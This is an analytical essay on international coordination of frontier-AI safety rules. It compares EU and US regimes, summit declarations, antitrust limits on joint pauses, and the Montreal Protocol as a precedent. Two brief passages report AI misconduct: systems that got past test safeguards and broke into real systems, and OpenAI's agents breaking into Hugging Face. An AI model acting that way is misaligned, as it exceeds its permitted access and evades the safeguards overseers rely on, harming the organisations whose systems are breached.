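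The numbers in the laws support this explanation, because they suggest that the states copied one another rather than the EU. The states used Biden's threshold of 10^26 instead of the EU's 10^25. California combined it with the $500 million revenue test, and New York and a bill in Massachusetts did the same. California also lowered the number of deaths in its definition of catastrophe from 100 to 50, and other states then adopted the lower figure.

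However, the argument explains similar laws better than similar conduct. A Brussels effect can also occur through companies' own conduct, without foreign legislation. Comparing legal texts would not reveal this, so researchers would need to choose something that only the EU requires, such as an assessment of large-scale manipulation, and check whether developers began doing it worldwide after August 2025.

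People who have worked on several of these texts could still draft a common definition of an incident fairly quickly, and officials could adopt it as guidance. But guidance could not settle the larger disagreement over how much harm should trigger a report, because legislators made that choice.

### What fragmentation has cost

No developer or government appears to have published a measured cost of complying with both the EU's frontier rules and the state laws. The available evidence concerns how much compliance work a company can reuse.

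Researchers at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' published safety frameworks with the measures in the EU code and found that they had much in common, according to CSIS. A company can therefore probably use most of one framework for all its regulators. But we cannot tell from this similarity how many staff a company needs to run the tests, check the legal differences and answer officials' questions.

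Reporting an incident will involve more duplicated work from January 2027. A developer whose model caused serious enough harm would then have to inform the AI Office, the California and New York offices and two Illinois agencies, with deadlines ranging from 72 hours to 15 days. It could meet all the deadlines by sending them one report within 72 hours, or sooner if the harm fell under the code's two-day limit or posed an imminent danger to life. Preparing the forms would cost little for a company with revenue above $500 million. Its lawyers would spend more time deciding whether a borderline event meets several different definitions, and that cost is harder to measure.

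Companies have made larger claims about products withheld from Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple delayed Apple Intelligence there the same year. Europeans did lose out, because they got these products late or not at all. But the explanation came from the companies, both of which were in dispute with European regulators at the time. Meta complained about data protection law and Apple about competition law, not about the safety duties in the AI Act, which did not yet apply.

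The clearest delays to frontier models in 2026 came from the US government, which issued an export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. These cases give little support to the claim that binding rules are what keep frontier models from European users. They also don't show that the EU's rules impose little burden, since a company might postpone a European launch without giving a reason.

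European regulators have had more trouble than European customers getting access to models. In May 2026 the Commission was still trying to arrange access to Claude Mythos Preview, which the UK institute had already tested. The Decoder reported that talks with Anthropic were harder than those with OpenAI. EFE reported that by late July the EU's cybersecurity agency could analyse the model, but the Commission was still negotiating terms that would protect European infrastructure and keep sensitive information from the company. The enforcement powers the Commission gained days later may not help much with a model that is not on general release, because the right to inspect depends on the same disputed question of when the Act begins to apply.

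## Agreements attempted across the divide, 2024 to 2026

Since May 2024, governments and companies with very different rules at home have tried at least six times to agree on AI safety. None of the resulting texts creates legal duties for a government. A government can sign such a text without a domestic statute, so a refusal probably isn't due to a lack of legal power.

### The Seoul commitments

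At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI companies made safety promises. Differences between national laws hardly mattered because the promises came from companies, not governments. The signatories came from countries including the United States, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds it had set.

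Outsiders can easily check the first promise but can hardly check the second. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies with new or updated frameworks in 2025, but this count does not show whether the companies followed them.

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 index gives a rough idea of what companies did, though it mostly measures disclosure. Of the seven developers it covers, all but DeepSeek had signed the Seoul commitments. Three of the six signatories had reported substantive tests for severe dangers. Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu had not, so weak disclosure was not confined to one country or one kind of oversight regime.

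The frameworks do little to coordinate one company's response with another's. Mengesha finds that the triggers in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind apply only within each company. Anthropic also allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them. This is understandable for a company facing competition, but it makes a signatory's safeguards depend on those of its least careful rival, which may not have signed any agreement.

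Several of the voluntary promises made in Seoul later became legal duties in the EU and in American states. The agreement may have made legislation easier by settling early what a safety framework should contain.

### The network of testing institutes

Governments agreed at Seoul to link their AI safety institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members included the EU, which was about to gain legal powers over developers, and countries such as Britain, Japan and Singapore, whose institutes relied on developers' voluntary cooperation.

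The members have run joint tests, in which several institutes put the same model through the same evaluation and compare their scores. Small differences in set-up can change a score, so a government needs to know whether it can rely on another country's results. The first exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, so no institute had to share confidential access or ask a developer's permission.

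In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. A government can support measurement whatever it thinks of regulation, and the neutral name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the group.

The British institute and the EU's AI Office can both exchange methods more easily than confidential results, and a lack of legal powers only partly explains why. The British institute needs a developer's goodwill to get access to a model and would probably need the developer's consent to share confidential findings. The AI Office can compel an evaluation, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules limit what it can then send abroad.

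Signatories of a November 2026 declaration from Paris promised to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format. This would help governments compare ordinary results. But a finding that a model can help someone build a weapon is almost certainly sensitive, so other governments could miss the results they most need.

### Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026

At the Paris summit in February 2025, 61 countries, including China, France and India, initially signed a statement on AI, according to Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris*. The text, reproduced in the Canadian Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), covered access to AI, jobs and energy use as well as safety. It set no tests or limits for frontier models.

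The United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris summit statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice-President Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Olson thought the British complaint was more sensible, and argued in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe* that the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments of earlier meetings into requirements.

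A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration. MeriTalk reported that Britain, the EU, China and Russia also signed, and The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* put the total at 86 countries and two international organisations. The declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", which was also US domestic policy.

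Neither declaration was binding, so the American government must have been reacting to the content or the politics. The EU also gave up nothing by signing in New Delhi, because its AI Act stayed in force. Governments with opposed domestic rules can therefore agree quite easily if none of them has to change anything, but these agreements add little to safety.

### The September 2026 call

The leaders of Norway and Finland launched a more demanding text on 21 September 2026, just before the UN General Assembly's annual debate. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) cites recent cases in which AI systems got past test safeguards and broke into real systems. It makes three requests:

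- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in every region access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

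The first list of signatories had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries the next day, and some reports gave 22. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may partly explain the different counts.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list. *22 nations, incluant plusieurs pays européens, soutiennent l'appel visant à maintenir l'IA* (2026) also lists South Korea as absent, and notes that the United States and China had rejected calls to slow development for safety. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. These countries have many users of frontier models but none of the leading developers.

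News reports made the call sound more like a demand for legislation than it was. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) described it as urging binding safety measures. But the call uses the word "mandatory" in its request to companies, to describe something their own protocols should include. A developer could satisfy that wording with an internal rule against releasing untested models, without any government passing a law. The leaders may well have wanted legislation, but they did not explicitly ask for it.

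The leaders proposed only to explore creating the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call created no agency and did not specify the thresholds that would trigger action. The missing thresholds are a serious weakness. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate policy in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When the players do not know where the danger point lies, contributions collapse, even among those who want to cooperate. Governments that agree to meet "when capability thresholds are crossed" could similarly wait for one another while they argue over whether a model has crossed one.

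Supporters saw the call as a start. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Singaporean Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* also quotes him on the need to "bring more countries along".

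### The November call from Paris

French President Emmanuel Macron held the next meeting on 9 November, partly by video. Leaders from Britain, Japan, Canada, Norway and several other countries took part, as did the US treasury secretary and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups as supporters. Some reports mention seven companies, the number that attended. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, less than four months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to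 BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

France was the only new government to sign the Paris text, although the drafters may have weakened the September version to attract more. The other government signatories, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, had all backed the September call. Britain and Japan attended but were not among the first signatories. Support grew among companies, which had not been invited to sign in September.

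| Subject | September call | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies should make testing before release mandatory | A common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks |
| Outside evaluators | Enough access to assess risks | Developers make evaluation by qualified independent experts easier |
| National law | Governments should coordinate common standards | Strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
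| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Stronger early warning and notification, and a study of a special mechanism for cooperation |
| Publication | Transparent safety protocols | Known capabilities, limits and risks, and a public repository of non-sensitive test results |
| International body | Explore an institution that can set standards and enable verification | Use existing networks |
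| Stopping a model | Human control as a general principle | Developers set up ways to interrupt a model |
| Whistleblowers | No provision | Governments set up confidential channels |
| Liability | No provision | Governments clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including across borders |
| Sanctions | None | None reported |

The Paris call appears to lack the two boldest parts of the September text, the explicit demand for mandatory testing before release and the proposal for a new institution with a role in verification. In exchange, the companies accepted more specific tasks, such as having a way to interrupt their models and publishing known risks. Outsiders can check whether a company publishes those risks. The provisions on whistleblowers and liability would also require governments to act domestically, perhaps by passing laws.

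The clause on national authorities matters most for the split between voluntary and mandatory regimes. It commits signatories to standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so the strength of the commitment depends on each country's domestic rules. In the EU, those standards are the AI Act's, which companies must follow anyway. A country with no binding standards could recognise a voluntary one or set none, so the clause would require much less there. This flexibility let governments with different systems sign one text.

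According to Libnanews (2026), the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable or system of sanctions. Libnanews also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that countries could oversee models in different ways. The declaration seems to allow for such differences, so it is not obvious why Japan held back.

The absence of Google, Meta and xAI limits the agreement more than the absence of any one small country, because a common evaluation framework that they do not use would leave out some of the most capable models. All three signed the White House Accord in September, so they do not object to every promise about outside evaluators. They may have preferred to deal with Washington, or they may have been waiting, since the Paris call remains open.

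### A stability board, and the EU's renewed push

Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. According to Uuk, the three civil-society groups behind November's open letter to EU leaders asked the EU to support it. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board's members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its decisions are not legally binding, but members agree on standards, carry them out under their own laws and review one another's progress.

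If Canada had the Financial Stability Board in mind as a model, the AI board would suit countries with different legal systems. The EU could apply an agreed test through the AI Act while Britain applied it with developers' consent, and each could review the other's results. But most members of the Financial Stability Board can already compel banks to provide information. An AI board whose members had to ask developers for access would have less to review. It would also achieve little without the United States and China, which both belong to the Financial Stability Board.

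The EU began a new push for a global agreement after the American elections in November. According to Uuk's summary of a *Financial Times* report, Brussels had failed to win Trump over and hoped that a weakened president and public anger at technology companies would improve its chances. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected contacts with the new Congress to help, though slowly. Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

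The elections will probably help less than European officials hope. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and two-thirds of the senators voting must then approve it. Trump could also veto a domestic safety law. European officials can usefully prepare for a later president, or encourage Congress to pass a narrow law, such as one requiring incident reports, that would make American cooperation more dependable.

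In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff of leading developers, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Governments are unlikely to meet that deadline. The September 2026 call was only for UN members to explore an institution.

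### When companies agree to slow down

If governments cannot agree, companies might try to coordinate among themselves. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing cooperation on safety for several weeks, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that development of the most advanced models should slow down. A company can delay its own models whenever it likes, but rivals that promise one another to do so may break competition law.

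The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors that jointly hold back products leave customers with less choice and probably higher prices, as a cartel does. Good motives are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected this as a reason to ban it.

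Informal government support does not solve the problem either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies claimed that officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how to obtain immunity and the companies had not followed that procedure. A president's signature on a voluntary accord may therefore not protect companies that promise to delay models.

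The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a method for testing cyberattack skills or adopting a common incident report form does not reduce anyone's output, and a court would probably weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. A minimum gap between releases or a joint cap on training compute would be much riskier. No American court appears to have ruled on a safety pause among AI developers, so their lawyers can only argue from cases like these.

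European law is somewhat more open to such arrangements. It also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that benefit consumers enough and restrict competition no more than necessary. In 1999 the European Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop making and importing their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit. AI developers could make a similar case for withholding a dangerous model, but American developers would still have to satisfy American law.

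A legal duty avoids most of these difficulties. If a statute requires every developer to delay a model until it passes a test, the companies have not agreed on anything among themselves. American law also generally allows competitors to lobby together for such a statute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would therefore take less legal risk by campaigning together for a compulsory pause than by agreeing with one another to pause voluntarily.

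Leading developers want official involvement. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all called for independent tests before release and for a single body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Each wanted the United States to lead. Anthropic's Amodei went furthest, proposing a federal agency that could block a release. If the companies ran such a body, a decision to shut out a competitor's model could look like a group boycott. A public agency with powers from Congress would not have that problem.

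Congress could instead exempt safety agreements from antitrust law and leave companies free to join. Officials have good reason to be suspicious of this, because large developers could agree on costly tests that small rivals cannot afford, or delay expensive new models while they keep selling the old ones, and justify both as safety measures. A narrow exemption could reduce this risk by requiring an official to approve each agreement, publish its terms and set an end date. Companies that chose to join would then be subject to binding supervision.

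### Cause or symptom

Whether a country's AI rules are voluntary or mandatory may have little influence on whether its government signs an international agreement. Dislike of regulation may lead a government both to keep its own rules voluntary and to refuse international commitments, so the two would occur together even if neither caused the other.

The American record fits this explanation well. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 under President Biden, although Congress had passed no law on frontier safety. Early in 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and within weeks his administration refused to sign the Paris statement. Congress had still passed no such law, but the new president had changed both the domestic rules and the foreign policy.

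A comparison across countries also suggests that whether a government has binding AI rules is a poor guide to whether it supported the September call. The table sorts some of the main countries by their national or EU rules.

| | First signatories of the September call | Not among the first signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on AI developers | Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain | China, France, South Korea |
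| No binding national law on frontier developers | Australia, Canada, Singapore | India, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States |

Only eight of the EU's 27 members were among the first signatories, although the AI Act applies in all of them. The Commission's president also signed, which may have led some governments to think they did not need to. South Korea did not sign, although its AI law took effect in January 2026. China's binding rules cover mainly public services, so China fits the top row less well than the others do.

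Whether a country has a major AI industry explains the list somewhat better. The United States, China and Britain are home to leading developers, and France, Japan and South Korea hope to build strong ones. Those governments have more to lose from outside inspection. But Canada, home to the developer Cohere, signed both texts, and France sponsored its own call seven weeks after not signing the first. A government may also decline to sign because it wants to lead a rival initiative, which could apply to Britain as well as France.

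Japan keeps its domestic AI rules light but puts considerable effort into international agreements. Its 2025 AI law has no penalties for developers. Japan also started the Hiroshima process, through which the G7 produced its voluntary code of conduct in 2023 and companies now report how they manage AI risks. A later joint statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, commends a revised version of the reporting framework and notes that many more companies take part. Japan's preference for voluntary rules has not stopped it from cooperating, but it does seem to affect the kind of cooperation Japan wants, since Takaichi insisted in November on room for different national approaches.

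Britain's domestic policy differs even more clearly from its diplomacy. It has no frontier law, yet it refused to sign the 2025 Paris statement for being too vague, and Burnham now wants a G20 compact with independent verification. A dislike of binding rules therefore probably does not explain both its domestic policy and its diplomacy. This evidence is limited, because no agreement has yet required Britain to accept an inspection or pass a law. Ministers also delayed their own bill partly to stay close to Washington, so Britain's domestic policy may reflect American preferences more than British ones.

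The Trump administration has accepted some international commitments on AI. The National reports that the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed a San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology, infrastructure and supply chains. The American government has also agreed to an incident channel with China. It seems willing to cooperate to protect American technology or prevent a clash between governments, but much less willing when an agreement might lead to limits on its companies.

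These cases suggest that politics decides who signs a non-binding text. They cannot show whether legal form matters for a binding treaty, such as one that limits training runs, because nobody has tried to conclude one across the divide.

A domestic system that at first reflects a government's preferences can become an obstacle when those preferences change. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on frontier models until August 2026. An American president elected in 2028 who wanted a binding agreement might move faster by borrowing from the state laws or the EU code. But the administration would still need a statute, trained inspectors and probably a few years before it could show other governments that American developers were complying.

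## Ozone-depleting chemicals: a split that ended in a treaty

Governments have signed a binding treaty despite a similar split before. In September 1987 they agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which the United States and Europe had regulated differently for almost ten years.

CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled the contents of spray cans, cleaned electronic parts and put the bubbles in plastic foam. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, suggested that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would cause more skin cancer. One country's emissions affected every other country, and officials had to rely on predictions because any loss so far was too small to detect.

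### A ban and a loose cap

In March 1978 three American agencies banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), chemical companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays in October, and manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them in December. Some medical inhalers, insecticides and aircraft maintenance products were exempt. Sweden prepared a similar ban for 1979, while Canada began with voluntary reductions and worked on a regulation.

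The American ban was fairly cheap because other propellants already existed. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 1977) found that sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less. Many companies had already switched after customers turned against CFCs, and emissions from sprays fell by about 41% between 1973 and 1977.

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, started with a resolution in May 1978 and adopted binding measures in 1980. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980) required member states to take "all appropriate measures" to ensure that their industries added no production capacity for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main types, and that by the end of 1981 they used at least 30% less of them in spray cans than in 1976.

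This decision bound governments, so a chemical company had a legal duty only if its own government created one. The decision set no penalties. A second decision in 1982 required member states only to cooperate with the European Commission on limiting emissions from foam, refrigeration and solvents. The Commission worked with industry associations on codes of practice for these uses.

The cap was also far above what companies were making. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1982) defined capacity as what the plants could produce running around the clock except on maintenance days, and put it at 480,000 tonnes a year. Actual output in 1984 was 310,193 tonnes, according to the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1985), so producers could have increased output by about 55% without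 exceeding the cap. The European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons on the Environment* (1980) acknowledged that spare capacity had existed for some years before the Council adopted the cap.

The target for spray cans required only a little more. European use in spray cans had already fallen by 23% between 1976 and 1979, before the decision, and by 1981 it was 34% below the 1976 level. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1981) would have frozen this use at the 1981 level, but the Council left the freeze out of the 1982 decision. Meanwhile, the use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in foam grew by 65% between 1976 and 1984, and total European output fell by only 5%. A later Community regulation, published on EUR-Lex, described the two decisions as "of limited effect".

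Both sides therefore had binding law, but American law banned a profitable activity, while European law mostly required governments to prevent an expansion that nobody needed.

### Each side proposes its own rules

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) decided in 1981 to begin work on a global convention. In 1983 the United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland proposed a worldwide ban on nonessential CFC sprays, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay based on a history by the American negotiator Richard Benedick. By early 1985 these countries, known as the Toronto group, were offering a choice of four packages. The European Commission's *Third Revised Draft Protocol on Chlorofluorocarbons* (1985) compares these packages with the Community's own proposal.

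| | Toronto group | European Community |
|---|---|---|
| Main proposal | A choice of packages, most of them requiring cuts of at least 70% in spray cans | A cap on production capacity and a 30% cut in spray cans |
| Rules already in place at home | US ban on most CFC sprays since 1978 | The same cap and the same cut since 1980 |
| Main weakness | Under most packages, other uses could grow without limit | Output could grow for years before reaching the cap |

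Each side asked the other to change while its own industry carried on much as before. The Community even proposed 1976 as the reference year for spray cans, when its companies had already cut their use by 35% from that year's level.

Each side was also right about the flaws in the other's proposal. The Commission calculated that if other uses grew by 3% a year, production would roughly triple before 2030 even with no growth in sprays. But it also estimated that European output might not reach the proposed cap until 2000. A treaty that banned sprays and set a lower cap on output would have been better than either proposal.

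Scientific disagreement explains little of the deadlock. The American and British governments reached different conclusions about whether to act, although they had similar predictions of ozone loss. In its 1980 review, the Commission reported that American studies predicted an eventual loss of about 15 to 18%, and British models 11 to 16%. British scientists were less confident, however, that such simple models described the real atmosphere.

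In March 1985 negotiators settled for the Vienna Convention, a treaty that provided for research and information exchange but set no limits on CFCs. President Reagan told the Senate in a message that the treaty could serve as a framework for later rules (Reagan Library, *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)*, 2024).

### What broke the deadlock

The American company DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with nearly a quarter of global capacity. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) uses interviews and company documents to trace how DuPont came to support international limits.

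DuPont at first opposed regulation of CFCs. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend regulation beyond sprays and eventually ban CFCs, DuPont helped organise an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist. The pressure to regulate soon eased, because the Reagan administration disliked new regulation and the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2 and 4% in reports of 1982 and 1983. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes, which were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

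Three things then changed within about two years. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act on its 1980 finding that CFCs were dangerous. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, a settlement required the agency to decide on domestic production by 1986. In spring 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. CFC use was also growing again, as refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam made up for the loss of sprays.

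In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began to reassess the risk at these higher levels of production. They found that continued growth would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario. The EPA was saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from accumulating. One of the scientists and the Alliance's director concluded that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. In September 1986 the Alliance, and then DuPont, announced support for international limits. Formal negotiations began that December.

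DuPont also had a commercial reason to change sides. It earned little from CFCs, partly because the spray ban had left American producers with too much capacity. Substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few companies had the expertise to make them. Customers wouldn't pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a limit, but only one that left room for growth. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, and it backed the eventual treaty largely because the likely alternative was a faster phase-out under American law alone.

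### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). It limited both production and consumption, so it met the Community's objection that a ban on sprays left other uses free to grow. Under the schedule given in a British minister's answer in Hansard (1988), countries would freeze five CFCs at 1986 levels by 1990, cut them by 20% by 1994 and by a further 30% by 1999. The protocol also froze halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992.

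The same percentage cut was easier for Europe than for the United States. Spray cans accounted for about 47% of the four main CFCs sold in the European Community in 1984, so Europe could achieve nearly the whole 50% cut by giving up sprays, as American companies had done in 1978. Cuts were measured from 1986 levels, so the United States got no credit for having acted early. British spray makers announced a voluntary phase-out of nonessential CFCs by the end of 1989, which a minister welcomed in another answer in Hansard.

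Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could delay each step of the treaty by ten years. They had caused little of the problem and wanted refrigerators, but their consumption was growing fast, so the treaty could have failed without them.

One fear was that American companies would lose business to European rivals under laxer rules. The common schedule dealt with that once the United States and Europe had both joined. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont's support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from the treaty.

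The limits on trade with non-members were aimed at countries that might stay out. Under Article 4 of the treaty text published by the FCDO (1990), Britain's foreign ministry, members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. They would later restrict imports of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators. Members could still trade with a non-member that showed it met the same limits on the chemicals as they did.

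Suppose a company had moved its CFC plant to a country outside the treaty. The protocol could take effect only after countries accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so from 1990 its trade limits would have shut the company out of at least that share of the market. Staying out had previously helped producers gain customers, and the trade limits reversed that advantage.

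American negotiators wanted still more assurance that the United States would not have to act alone. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* reported a US proposal that would have let any country with at least 10% of world production keep the treaty from taking effect. Several allies objected that this could delay the treaty indefinitely, and negotiators settled on the two-thirds rule.

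The protocol also allowed members to tighten its limits, which they had to review beginning in 1990 and at least every four years after that. If they could not agree unanimously on deeper cuts to chemicals already on the list, a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption of those chemicals could impose them. The new cuts bound every member without a new ratification. In London in June 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply.

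### Rival explanations

According to one account, companies that face strict rules at home stop opposing a treaty and start asking for one, because they want their foreign competitors to face the same rules. NRDC draws this lesson from the case, saying that the Reagan administration knew American companies would be at a disadvantage if they alone could not use CFCs.

This explanation fits the events of 1986 well, but not the earlier years. Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the spray ban, yet DuPont spent the next eight years resisting regulation instead of seeking a treaty, so a strict law already in force was evidently not enough to change its position. DuPont began to support a treaty when it expected a much wider law that it could not stop, and when it had something to sell under that law. The explanation also covers only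 American companies, since European producers faced no comparable threat at home.

Cheap substitutes explain the spray bans better than they explain the treaty. In 1987 the replacements for refrigeration were still expensive and years from market. Benedick (2005) told the Senate that governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had insisted that alternatives did not exist or cost too much. Those governments were defending their industries, so they had reason to exaggerate, but DuPont's decision to drop its research suggests the cost was real. Some substitutes became cheap only after companies had to look for them. Electronics firms began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions instead of waiting for DuPont's product. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, the political scientist Roger Pielke treats technology and regulation as influencing each other.

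*Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of DuPont's CFC patents to the 1940s. Patent expiry is therefore an unlikely reason for the company's change of policy in 1986, although some observers have suggested that it was why DuPont wanted to replace CFCs.

DuPont said it had simply followed the science. The strongest evidence for this is from March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. But governments had signed the protocol six months earlier, while scientists were still arguing about what caused the Antarctic hole. Proof that chlorine was responsible came almost immediately after the signing. Scientific agreement therefore explains the 1990 phase-out better than it explains the first treaty.

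Edward Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, argues that official international assessments limited what negotiators could plausibly claim, which individual findings had failed to do. He credits later progress partly to expert panels on technology, through which companies learned how quickly they could do without CFCs. His account fits the slow start and the rapid phase-out better than the idea that proof alone persuaded governments.

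Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that politics, science and economic incentives were all necessary. That seems right, though each contributed differently. The ozone hole and the lawsuit made American regulation likely, which gave DuPont a reason to want a treaty. The trade limits then made it costly for other countries to stay out.

### Where frontier AI differs

Frontier AI resembles CFCs in having few producers. In the early 1980s about 20 companies produced some 90% of the world's CFCs, which made a limit on production easy to check. AI developers may also want common rules for the reason DuPont did, and several already say they do.

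However, DuPont could replace a low-margin product with a more profitable one that did the same job. AI developers have few such substitutes, because the capability that makes a model dangerous is often what customers pay for. For example, people who repair software flaws need a model that can find them. A company with unusually good safeguards might profit from a law that required them, but it would still lose some sales of its best models.

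Measurement is also harder for AI. A tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage wherever it comes from, so governments could agree on percentage cuts and count tonnes. They can count training compute, but it is a much less reliable measure of the danger.

AI's military value may be the largest obstacle. No government expected a military advantage from making more refrigerant, whereas the United States and China both want the best models for their armed forces and intelligence services. This also makes the treaty's trade limits a weaker precedent. Belfield's proposal would similarly restrict trade by denying advanced chips to countries without certified oversight, but the United States already restricts chip sales to China for military reasons. The proposal would push China to join only if joining restored its access to chips, which would require the United States to be willing to sell them.

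## Genetically modified food: a split that lasted

Europe and the United States settled their differences over CFCs in about ten years, but they have disagreed about genetically modified (GM) food since the 1990s. GM plants carry genes that scientists have added or changed in the laboratory, most often so that the crop survives a weedkiller or produces its own insecticide. The two legal systems differ on GM food much as they do on frontier AI. A developer can consult the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new GM food in the United States, but must get authorisation before selling one in the EU.

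### An invitation and a permit

American officials who spoke of an "FDA for AI" in 2026 were thinking of how the agency licenses medicines. For GM food, the same agency relies on an invitation. FDA's *Statement of Policy* (1992) left developers responsible for the safety of new foods and encouraged them to consult the agency before sale. Guidance from the FDA (1997) sets out the steps:

- The developer may meet officials early to learn which safety questions it should answer.
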